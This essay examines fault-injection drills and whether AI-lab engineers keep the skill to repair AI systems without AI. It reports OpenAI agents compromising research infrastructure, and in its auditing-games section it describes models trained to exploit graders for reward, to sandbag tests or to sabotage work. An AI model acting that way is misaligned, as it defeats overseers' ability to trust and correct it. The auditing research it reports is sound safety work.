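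| Fault | Missed the limit with clear symptoms | Missed the limit with masked or misleading symptoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken tube | 1 of 14 crews | 7 of 14 crews |
| Stuck relief valve | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Lost water supply | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The result for the relief valve is striking despite the small number of crews, because every crew faced the same fault and only the indicator differed. If the indicator had made no difference and the researchers had divided the crews at random, a split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 1,700 experiments.

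Some crews missed a limit but still dealt with the fault. Every crew eventually closed off the leaking generator, and the seven that missed the limit for starting emergency cooling started it within another 25 minutes. In the Halden study and a similar American one, some operators followed procedures literally, even waiting for conditions to worsen until the readings met the written criterion. Engineers could make the same mistake by waiting for an alarm before they investigate a training run.

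### Adding surprise to repair drills

An organiser can make a drill harder by keeping the fault and changing its symptoms, as the Halden researchers did with the relief valve. The checkpoint fault that leaves Adam without its running averages can make the training error jump sharply at one optimizer setting and barely move at another. The organiser could give each version to half of the teams. If only the teams that see a jump find the fault, they have probably learned to investigate jumps but not to check what a restart restores.

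One fault can also mask another. Suppose a bad chip crashes a training run, and the error jumps after the restart because the averages are missing. The engineers find the chip and could plausibly blame it for the jump, since it might have corrupted the weights before the crash. If they only replace the chip, they will miss the more important fault, the missing averages. The error would still jump if they restarted from an older checkpoint, saved before the chip went bad, which would show that something else is wrong.

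The organiser should score each fault separately and give some teams only the checkpoint fault. If most of those teams repair it but most teams that also have the bad chip don't, the chip is probably masking the checkpoint fault.

Teams also shouldn't know the date of the drill or which part of the system will break. Google gives months of notice before DiRT, but a team that knows it will face a checkpoint fault on Thursday can spend Wednesday reading the checkpoint code. The organiser could pick a random working day in each quarter and hand over the copy of the system without saying which part is broken. The engineers would still realise it was a drill, so they wouldn't be completely surprised. They would also need colleagues to cover their ordinary work at short notice.

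The laboratory should report results for familiar and novel faults separately. At Halden, crews met the limit for the broken tube in 93% of plain runs and 50% of masked runs, or 71% of all runs. If there had been nine plain runs for every masked one, the overall figure would have been 89%, even with crews that were no better at either kind. A laboratory could likewise raise its overall repair rate just by running more drills on familiar faults.

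The organiser should decide before each drill whether the fault counts as novel for that team, so that the outcome doesn't influence the classification. New combinations of familiar faults should count as novel, because they caused a lot of trouble for crews that had trained for the individual events. A team will usually have few novel drills, so its measured repair rate for them will be imprecise. If it repairs two novel faults out of four, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 15% to 85%. Publishing that range is still better than pooling the four drills with 16 successful repairs of familiar faults, which would hide the two failures.

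### The value of rehearsal

Rehearsal is still worthwhile when real faults repeat. Practice probably helps explain why 13 of the 14 crews at Halden handled the plain version in time. Many faults in training systems recur. In ByteDance's record, CUDA errors and other errors with a clear signal made up 72% of the incidents. For faults like these, a laboratory needs people who can carry out a known repair quickly, and a predictable drill is a good way to teach and test that skill.

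But rehearsed responses have limits. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover. They also expect surprising events to become rarer and more peculiar as automation improves. If the same happens in AI laboratories, testing people on familiar faults will reveal less about how well they can do the work still left to them.

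Full surprise is also much safer in a simulator. The four pilots who lost control in the Dutch experiment came to no harm, but engineers who mistake a planted fault in a live training run for a real one may take drastic action. If they discard a day of work on 10,000 chips, they waste 240,000 chip-hours. Frequent surprise drills on live systems could also lead people to dismiss a real failure as another exercise. Running surprise drills on a separate copy of the system avoids most of this risk.

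## Measured repair ability of people and AI agents

Pilots and reactor crews practise for emergencies because their ordinary work gives them few chances to handle one. Engineers at AI laboratories may also come to have few such chances as AI agents take over monitoring and troubleshooting. Experiments show that people who learn with AI can end up worse at working without it, but those experiments tested people on quizzes, puzzles and small programs, not on repairing an AI system.

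### Bainbridge's ironies

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant leaves its operators with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They are also expected to take over when the automation fails. Something is usually wrong by then, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice.

Operators lose two kinds of knowledge. The first is how the plant behaves. People learn this by applying what they know and seeing what happens, and they recall it less easily if they rarely need it. The second is a sense of what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An engineer suddenly called to a training run that an agent has watched for three weeks would start without a feel for what the run is doing.

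Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, software that keeps restarting a crashing program could hide the cause for months.

Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. AI laboratories may be at the same stage, since many of their engineers learned to debug before AI could do it for them. If so, a good drill result this year is weak evidence of how well the staff will perform in ten years.

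Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is short and mostly an argument, although it draws on other people's studies. Software engineers also direct the AI and review its work, while plant operators mainly monitor, so engineers' skills may fade more slowly. Their attitudes may differ too. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual. METR had the opposite problem, because many software developers didn't want to work without AI.

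### Routine work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence that agents are taking over this kind of work. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human labour. Staff said that agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers are also posting less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help.

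This has freed experts to improve the systems, but they also saw many different faults in those sessions. An expert who no longer hears about other people's problems gets less practice at diagnosis, as Bainbridge would predict. OpenAI hasn't measured whether that has happened.

The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows that agents are much better at some tasks than others. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks involving writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People are therefore probably losing more practice at noticing training failures than at writing code to run models. Neither figure measures repair, and both cover only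 the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents.

Agents are also handling longer tasks. In October they completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase may not be entirely due to better agents.

In the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that losing the agents would seriously set back their work.

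A laboratory may have to restrict its agents even when they work well. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this work of shutting down and restoring the service people did without AI, but a laboratory in this position might reasonably want people to do some of it without AI.

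### Learning with AI, then working without it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic trial on coding skills, found that programmers who had used AI scored 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. Shen and Tamkin randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups of 26. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took the 14-question quiz without AI.

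The gap of 17 percentage points is imprecise because the study had so few people, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 30 points. The especially wide gap in debugging is weaker evidence than the overall result, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison in advance. But they plausibly attribute it to practice at small repairs, since people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

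It also mattered how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
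| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who relied on the assistant for debugging had the lowest scores, which is worrying because Anthropic's staff say fixing errors is one of their most common uses of Claude. However, the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so weaker programmers may have relied on the assistant because they needed more help with debugging.

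The experiment measured how well people learned something new in about half an hour, so it doesn't show whether experienced engineers forget how to debug systems they already know. But at a laboratory where AI keeps adding new code, much of what engineers need to know for a repair will be new to them. Developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* also reported that with AI they learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially.

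In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, and predictions based on their scores with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. A laboratory could likewise overestimate its engineers' ability to repair faults unaided if it judged them by how quickly they repair faults with Claude or Codex.

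A test taken without AI may distinguish between people whose AI-assisted work looks the same. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao argues that some programmers use AI to learn faster while others let it replace their practice, and that both groups can produce equally good work with AI. The data are consistent with AI-free qualification tests admitting the first group and excluding the second. But Yao inferred who used AI from signs such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick debugging retries, which might also appear in a programmer who was just getting better.

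Using AI doesn't inevitably weaken people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, people's later ability to work without AI is often unchanged or lower, and that the result depends heavily on how they interact with the AI. It also says that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Changing code that others wrote with AI

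Even if engineers keep their skills, AI-written code could be harder for people to work on. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, new developers each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase, without AI.

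The second group of developers took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the earlier developer had used AI, with no statistically significant differences. A small effect is still possible, but the result is some reassurance that AI assistance doesn't automatically produce code that people can't follow.

This result seems more encouraging than Shen and Tamkin's, but Borg and colleagues tested how using AI affects the code, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested how it affects the person using it. Nearly all the developers in Borg and colleagues' second phase were people who did not habitually work with AI. The researchers preferred them because they were less likely to break the rules by using it. These developers' skills had probably suffered little from AI. At an AI laboratory, both the engineers' skills and the code could suffer, because the engineers use AI every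 day and AI has written most of the new code.

The experiment also took place in late 2024, before agents that write whole programs were common. Developers in the first phase mostly worked alongside an assistant and could keep track of what it produced. The application was much smaller than a laboratory's training software. In the second phase, people had to add features, which depends less on understanding the whole program than tracing an unexplained failure does.

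A laboratory could fill part of this gap with repair drills. It could plant the same kind of fault in code that people wrote and in similar code that AI wrote, then assign teams to each at random. If teams repaired 80% of the faults in the first group and 50% in the second, who wrote the code would probably matter, provided that both groups were equally complicated. Testing how working with AI affects the engineers would be harder, because a laboratory may have nobody left who works without it.

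### Tests that plant faults for AI agents

Researchers already use planted faults to test AI agents. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave agents everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or processing a return, and planted faults in some of their software tools. A tool might time out, refuse a request because it had received too many, return only part of an answer or change the format of its data. A program graded the final state, checking, for example, whether a flight booking was confirmed and had the right passenger's name.

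An agent can pass this benchmark without repairing anything. If a request times out, the agent can often retry it. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can work around a fault, much as Chaos Monkey tested whether Netflix could work around a lost server.

Gupta compared a simple agent with one that also reflected on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 81%, and the reflective one from 35 of 52, or 67%. Gupta suggests that reflection may make the effects of faults worse, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best, so the scores mainly illustrate the method.

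Gupta ran each benchmark task twice and counted how often the agent succeeded both times. With all the tools working, the simple agent completed 87.5% of its travel runs but succeeded on both attempts at only 75% of the tasks. The same measure would be valuable in a repair test, because a laboratory using an agent for an emergency repair needs to know how often it will fail at something it has done before.

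ChaosEater came closer to testing repair, but it checked its work with tests it had written itself. An independent grader would be more convincing.

### A human baseline

An agent's score doesn't show whether people could have made the same repairs. To find out, researchers would have to give people and agents the same faults. Test beds built around IT faults, such as ITBench, AIOpsLab and SREGym, are a better starting point than a benchmark about booking flights. In principle, an organiser could give an engineer the same broken system, logs and commands as an agent.

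The most useful result would be a list of which faults people and agents could each repair. Suppose agents repair 40 of 50 faults and people repair 30, including 25 that the agents also repaired. Then there are 15 faults that only agents could repair and five that only people could. Without AI, the laboratory would be stuck on 15 more faults, although the totals differ by only ten. It should study those 15 most closely, because they show where it depends on AI.

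People are much harder to test repeatedly than AI agents. An organiser can erase an agent's memory and give it the same fault ten times, but an engineer who has repaired a fault once will remember the answer. Testing 20 faults ten times each takes 200 runs of an agent, or ten engineers who each face all 20 faults. At three hours per fault, the engineers would spend 600 hours in total, or about 15 working weeks.

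The choice of engineers would also affect the result. Freelancers who had never seen the system would probably do worse than the staff who run it, so their scores would understate human repair ability. Scores from a laboratory's best engineers would overstate it. The comparison that matters to a laboratory is between its agents and the people who would be on call.

Organisers would also have to make sure that nobody used AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The problem disappeared only when they moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Cheating on that scale could greatly inflate a baseline. If people repair 40% of faults alone and 90% with AI, and 30% of them cheat, the measured rate would be 55% instead of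 40%.

As in a repair drill, both people and agents should have to explain the fault and predict what a further change would do. The prediction matters especially for agents, because they can write a convincing explanation that is wrong.

### Teaching people to find faults

If people do badly in such tests, training may help a great deal. Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training*, watched technicians troubleshoot in realistic settings and designed a new course from what they saw. The course taught a general strategy for finding faults and a way to break a system down by function at several levels of detail. Technicians who took it solved twice as many malfunctions as those with traditional training, and took less time. They also learned to troubleshoot in a more explicit and uniform way, which would make a team's reasoning easier to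 score.

The new method also took less time to teach. According to *Structured Troubleshooting* (2002), a conference paper about the same method, the traditional training could be a third shorter without making technicians any worse at troubleshooting.

For a training system, the top level of the breakdown might contain data loading, calculation, checkpoints and communication between chips. Checkpoints would divide into saving and loading, and loading would divide into restoring the weights, Adam's averages and the step counter. An engineer who sees the error rise suddenly after a restart could then check each function, even without having read the code before. This is close to what Bainbridge wanted, because the strategy doesn't depend on having seen the fault already.

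The technicians were beginners, so experienced engineers might gain less. Software also changes faster than most equipment, so somebody has to keep the breakdown up to date. An AI could draft it, but a mistake would send engineers to the wrong part of the system. People should therefore check the draft against the code while the AI is still available to answer questions.

A laboratory could run drills before and after such a course, using different faults of similar difficulty. If scores rose sharply, the engineers had probably lacked a good method more than knowledge of the system, which the laboratory could fix fairly easily. If scores barely changed, the laboratory would have more reason to suspect that nobody understood the code well enough to repair it.

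## Kinds of understanding that repair drills miss

An engineer with a good troubleshooting method can repair code they have never read. That is very useful in an outage, but it means a team could pass every repair drill and still lack knowledge it would need for a rebuild. Organisers can close some of these gaps by changing the drills, although several of the changes turn a drill into a small rebuild.

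### The advantage of a working reference

A planted fault usually affects a few lines of code and leaves the rest of the design intact. With the checkpoint fault, for example, the code that saves a checkpoint still lists the weights, both of Adam's averages and the step counter, but the code that loads one skips the averages. An engineer can compare the two, spot the difference, and fix it by copying and adapting the lines that load the weights, without knowing what the averages are for. A team writing this code from scratch has to know that Adam will need the averages after a restart.

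Software researchers call a version of this idea the plastic surgery hypothesis. As *Ammonia* (2020) explains it, the pieces of code in a change often already exist somewhere in the program. Some automatic repair tools therefore look for fixes by copying code from elsewhere in the program. But *RePurr* (2025), which describes a tool for repairing children's programs, notes that the hypothesis may fail for small, unfinished programs, so its tool can also borrow from teachers' solutions and other pupils' attempts. A rebuild team also starts with an unfinished program, but it has no teacher's solution to borrow from.

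Engineers also use working references to find silent faults in training systems. According to *TTrace* (2025), developers typically step through the faulty program and compare its intermediate numbers with those from a trusted implementation. In a 96-layer model, they can find the first layer where the numbers go wrong in seven comparisons by halving the range of suspect layers each time. They don't have to work out the right numbers themselves, because the reference supplies them.

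Finding the fault may be most of the work of repair. *Debugging* (Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2008) studied 21 students learning to program. They found 70% of the faults and fixed 97% of those, leaving about 32% unfixed, nearly all because they never found them. Professionals working on much larger programs may differ, but if they are at all similar, a drill mostly measures how well people search for faults, whereas a team rebuilding a system has to supply the design before there is anything to search.

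People can come away from the same repair with very different knowledge, and a score for the repair alone would not show the difference. Francel and Rugaber gave 17 final-year students a program of about 200 lines with one wrong line, along with its incorrect output and the correct output. After debugging it, the students had to mark the statements needed to calculate the two incorrect values. Four students had looked almost only at code that could affect those values, and they got nine statements wrong on average. The other 13 had searched more widely and got 20 wrong on average, even though they had also examined more of the relevant code. The students chose their own methods, so the four may have done better because they were better programmers.

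An organiser can weaken the reference by deleting code instead of altering it. For the checkpoint fault, that would mean removing the saving and loading code from the copy, along with older versions and any documents that describe them. The team would then have to decide what a checkpoint must contain. This is less realistic as an emergency, since engineers can normally look at last month's code. It also takes longer. Rewriting one function might take an afternoon, but rewriting all the checkpoint code could take weeks, which would make the exercise a rebuild of one part.

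### Why the design was chosen

A team can repair a system without knowing why its designers preferred that design to the alternatives. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) treated this kind of knowledge as the main product of programming. He argued that programmers build a "theory" of their program, which lets them explain how it relates to the task it performs, justify each part and say how best to change it. In his view, code and documents can't fully convey this theory.

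His main example is a compiler. One group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler and had the full code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the original programmers. Even so, for several major extensions, they proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, when they could have used facilities described at length in the documents. The original programmers noticed this instantly and suggested better solutions. Other people later took over the compiler without the original programmers' help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but all the additions had made it useless.

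Naur claims that nobody can recover a program's theory from its documents alone. His evidence is thin, only a couple of cases from experience, but people can plausibly work on code for a long time without learning the reasons behind it. Von Mayrhauser and Vans, in *Program Understanding Behavior During Debugging of Large Scale Software*, recorded four professionals thinking aloud as they worked on programs of at least 40,000 lines. One knew the programming language well but was new to the application, communication software. Only 13% of his recorded steps dealt with the application itself, and the rest were about the code.

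For a training system, an organiser could offer the team two repairs that both remove the jump in the error. One loads the saved averages. The other stops saving them and resets Adam's step counter after every restart. Because Adam keeps two averages for every weight, not saving them would make checkpoints about a third of the size. The team has to choose one repair and say when the other would be better. A good answer might be that the smaller checkpoints make sense if restarts are rare, but that a run that crashes every few hours would repeatedly lose useful information.

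The organiser can test the prediction by running both versions. This is useful if an AI chose the design, because there may be no human designer to judge the answer. A drill like this works for choices that a short experiment can settle, but it doesn't help much with choices such as the mix of data, whose consequences appear only after months of training.

### Building and starting in the right order

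In most drills, nearly everything is already running. People can therefore pass without knowing how to start the system when everything is off.

Suppose a serving system has three supporting services. The scheduler, which assigns programs to machines, reads its settings from a settings store. The settings store needs a password from a password service, and the password service can't start until the scheduler assigns it a machine. Engineers can easily restart any one of these while the other two are running. If all three are down, none can start, and somebody has to know how to break the loop, perhaps by starting the password service by hand on a spare machine. Google had a simpler version of this problem when it turned off a data centre and its machines couldn't get network addresses.

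The obvious change is a cold-start drill, in which the organiser switches off an entire copy of the system, deletes the compiled programs and asks the team to restore it from the source code. This should reveal most circular dependencies, including build tools that need an earlier version of themselves. It also takes fairly little work, because nobody has to write much new code. The copy must not use the live system's services, though, or the team could pass without encountering a circular dependency.

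A cold start tests whether people know what order to start a system's parts in, but not what order to write them in. Experienced engineers might first write a slow, simple training program for a single chip, so they can check the version for thousands of chips against it. Knowing to build that reference first is a large part of knowing how to rebuild the system, and a drill can't test it if the reference already exists.

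### Parts that no drill has touched

A laboratory that bases its drills on past incidents will never test people on a part that has never failed. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, could easily be such a part, since it is small and may run for years without trouble. But if a rebuilt tokenizer numbers the tokens differently, a model that has already been trained will receive the wrong input and produce nonsense. A team might pass every drill even if no member knows how the tokenizer handles spaces, rare characters or Thai.

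Choosing parts at random is better than choosing them from the incident record, but it still leaves many untested. If a system has 30 parts and the organiser picks one at random for each of 20 drills, the chance that a given part never comes up is (29/30)²⁰, or about 51%, so roughly 15 parts would go untested. If the organiser never repeated a part, 20 drills would leave ten untested, and 30 drills would cover every part once.

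Even then, one fault tests only some of what there is to know about a part. Foley's driving examiner can generalise from one car to others because cars have similar controls. But the tokenizer and the software that lets chips communicate have very little in common, so an engineer who can repair one may be unable to repair the other. More drills narrow this gap, which makes it mainly a matter of resources. The organiser should also generate the list of parts from the code, because people may have forgotten the ones that never break, or never known that an AI added them. No list of parts will reveal kinds of fault that nobody has seen, which are a separate problem.

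### Noticing trouble without being told

Everyone in a drill knows that something may be wrong. Including some drills without a fault helps, but the engineers still spend those hours checking whether one system is healthy, while on an ordinary day they have other work to do.

In the discussion by Robbins and colleagues, John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy cites four abilities that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel considers essential to resilience: knowing what to expect, what to look for, how to respond and what has just happened. A repair drill mostly tests how a team responds, and a team that responds very well could still fail to notice a silent fault for weeks.

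BLOOM's drifting layers went unnoticed for ten days, and the usual graphs may not reveal such faults. According to *TTrace*, a training program with a silent fault can have much the same error curve as a healthy one, and the size of its gradients can look normal too. Engineers need to know which other measurements to take and have some reason to take them.

To test this, an organiser could plant a silent fault in a small training job that a team is already running, and count the days until somebody reports it. Staff would know that this might happen during the year, but not when or in which job. The organiser would reveal any fault that nobody had found after, say, two weeks. This would test most of what repair drills miss, because people would have to notice the fault during normal work. But it would spoil real experiments and annoy researchers who lost two weeks of results. A laboratory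 could probably do this only a few times a year, on jobs whose results it could do without.

### Interactions at full scale

A drill on an eight-chip copy of a system can't show whether a team understands what happens when thousands of chips work together. Llama 3's training on 16,384 chips was interrupted once every 2.78 hours on average. If interruptions are proportional to the number of chips, an eight-chip copy would be interrupted about once every 237 days.

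The number of chips also affects how often interruptions overlap. Suppose the system takes 20 minutes to recover from a failed chip. The chance of another interruption in that time would be about 11% in the Llama 3 run and about one in 17,000 on eight chips. Recovery code that can't handle a second failure would therefore break within days on the large system but appear to work on the small one, so engineers who had only used the small copy might never think about the problem.

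An organiser who knows about an interaction can force it to happen on the copy, in this case by crashing a second chip during the recovery. Interactions that nobody has thought of are harder to stage. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025), a study of the software that spreads language models over many chips, notes that repairing some faults in this software takes deep knowledge of the architecture and several steps of reasoning. An organiser without that knowledge couldn't invent such a fault.

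A laboratory could run a few drills on the full system just before a large training run begins, when the chips are ready and there is no training progress to lose. Two hours on 10,000 chips would use 20,000 chip-hours, over 300 times as many as a full day's drill on eight chips. That might be acceptable once or twice a year. These drills would still miss problems that build up over weeks, so this gap can be narrowed but not closed.

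### Making the system do something new

Repairing a system means making it do what it did before. Laboratories often want their systems to do new things, such as train on new chips or accept longer inputs, and people who can repair a system may not know how to extend it.

The way people read code during a repair is part of the reason. An engineer can study a program systematically or look up only what the task seems to need. Von Mayrhauser and Vans cite an earlier experiment by Littman and others, in which programmers who read systematically were more successful at modifying a program. Those who looked things up as needed got an incomplete picture, so their changes were more likely to contain errors. But nobody can read a very large program from beginning to end, certainly not during an outage. An engineer under time pressure is right to read selectively but may therefore learn little beyond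 the repair.

Once the team has repaired the checkpoint fault, the organiser can ask it to modify the system, for example by replacing Adam with an optimizer that keeps three running values for each weight instead of two. Counting the weight itself, a run would then store four numbers per weight instead of three. For a model with 100 billion weights, at four bytes per number, that is 1.6 terabytes instead of 1.2. The software must fit the new values into the chips' memory, divide them among the chips along with the weights, and restore them after a restart. A team that repaired the old code by copying a pattern could easily overlook one of these requirements.

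Asking a team to modify the system tests this understanding better than any change to the fault would. The main difficulty is judging the result, because automatic tests check only whether the new version works, and the patches in Naur's example might well have worked. The organiser could ask a different team to make another modification afterwards and time them. If the first team left the code in a mess, the second should be slower, although it would take several teams to tell whether the code or the choice of engineers caused the delay.

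### Faults in what a model has learned

Every fault discussed so far has been in hardware, software or data that engineers can correct or replace. But a model's learned behaviour is spread over billions of weights, so there is no faulty part to swap. Suppose a small share of the training examples rewards flattery (the fault), and the finished model flatters its users (the failure). Deleting the examples repairs the training system, but the model will keep flattering users until someone trains it further or trains a new one.

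Repairing a model's bad behaviour usually means training it further, then testing whether the behaviour has gone. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design such training for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods significantly reduced these behaviours. People could judge the reduction by the same measurements without learning how the model's weights produced the behaviour.

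Researchers use auditing games to test whether people can find such behaviour. One team trains it into a model, and another has to discover it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to secretly pursue high marks from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model for up to three days without knowing its goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

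Access seems to matter for AI agents too. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving agents the same challenge. Tools for examining the model's internal calculations and searching its training data were key to their success.

Later games have varied the behaviour and added healthy models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team to pick out models that deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained models to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not train them to hide it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and had an AI agent look for them.

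| Game | Who investigated | Time or effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams of people | Up to three days | Three teams found the goal |
| Anthropic, same model | AI agents | Single attempts, then many combined | Found in 13% of single attempts and 42% of combined ones |
| Taylor and colleagues | One team of three or four people | 160 person-hours, then another 80 | One of five models judged correctly, then two |
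| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent | Two hours | All five models judged correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent | 16 attempts per model with each set of tools | Found in 22% to 51% of attempts, depending on how the researchers had trained the model |

In the first phase, Taylor's team judged only one of five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and accusing all three healthy ones. Tossing coins would get two or three right on average. The organisers had given some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, and these looked suspicious. Treutlein and colleagues got a much better result in far less time, but their saboteurs weren't trying to hide. The two studies are best read as a hard case and an easy one, so the better result doesn't show that auditors improved.

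These games are a form of fault injection in that the organisers plant a known problem and keep it secret from the people they are testing. In some ways they are better designed than most repair drills. Nobody points the auditors to a symptom, so they have to notice the problem themselves. Including healthy models reveals false alarms, and Taylor's team needed to support each accusation with evidence a referee could follow.

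However, most of the games end at the diagnosis. Taylor and colleagues are an exception, and their result somewhat weakens the case for treating repair as evidence of understanding. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model, whether or not the team had identified it. The training therefore worked without a diagnosis, as rolling back a release can. It also sometimes improved healthy models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had a fault.

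A correct diagnosis is also harder to define. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a language model acting as an auditor read other models' answers and had to describe any hidden behaviour it found. For the models in which the researchers had originally planted the behaviour, the auditor described it exactly in only 62% of cases, even with 50 answers to a direct question. Some of its other descriptions were partly right but missed the mechanism. When the instructions barred a model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor rarely recognised a healthy model as healthy.

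The planted behaviours may not be much like real ones either. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent was more successful with models trained on documents describing a behaviour than with models trained on examples of it. They think behaviour planted by narrow extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. Models also have oddities of their own, so an auditor might get no credit for reporting a genuine problem that the organisers hadn't planted.

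Finally, most of the recent games rely on AI, so they don't measure what people can do alone. Treutlein's agent produced about 2,100 conversations with the test models. By itself it would have caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its overall summaries left out the evidence against the other two. The human auditor caught those two by reading some of the conversations that the agent had rated most worrying. Reading all 2,100 at three minutes each would have taken 105 hours, not counting the time to write them. To find out how well its staff could audit a model without AI, a laboratory would have to run a separate game with much more time and probably fewer models. A full rebuild wouldn't test this, since people can build a sound training system and still fail to notice what a model has learned from it.

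### People who can rebuild but not repair

A rebuild tests everything a drill does, and more, only if people rebuild the same system. If engineers could choose their own design, they would probably write something simpler that they understand and could repair. But they might still be unable to find a fault in the much larger system that an AI had built.

Naur thought that if everyone who understands a program has gone, it is usually better to discard the code and let a new team solve the problem afresh than to try to revive the program. He expected the new program to be more likely to succeed and to cost no more, because fitting a new theory to somebody else's code is slow and frustrating. If he is right, a team could fail every repair drill on an AI-built system and still be able to rebuild it.

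His other main example, which supports the same point, is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines that a company sold and adapted for each customer. The company's own fault-finders had worked with the system full-time for several years, since it was being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documents that would help. The customers' programmers had the documents and full guidance, yet kept running into difficulties that the fault-finders could clear up easily. Some of those programmers may have been capable of writing a monitoring system, but they lacked long experience of this one.

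Some evidence suggests that programming and debugging also differ as general skills. In the study by Fitzgerald and colleagues, 21 students each did a programming task and a debugging task. Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers, but some of the good programmers were not good at debugging. These were beginners working on short programs, so the result is weak evidence about senior engineers, but it fits the idea that the two abilities overlap without either including the other.

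A laboratory would need different abilities in different emergencies. If its AI is down for a day and a training run has stalled, it needs people who can repair the existing system, because writing a better one would take too long. If it has stopped trusting its AI-written code, it may want to discard much of that code, and the ability to rebuild matters more.

Starting afresh has limits that Naur's argument doesn't cover. A finished model's weights work only with software that performs the same calculations, so a new serving system has to match the old one in many details, including the tokenizer. A simpler training system may also keep the chips less busy with useful work. If it keeps them only half as busy, a three-month run will take six. The engineers would then have to recover the lost speed, and they might still need to understand the old code to do so.
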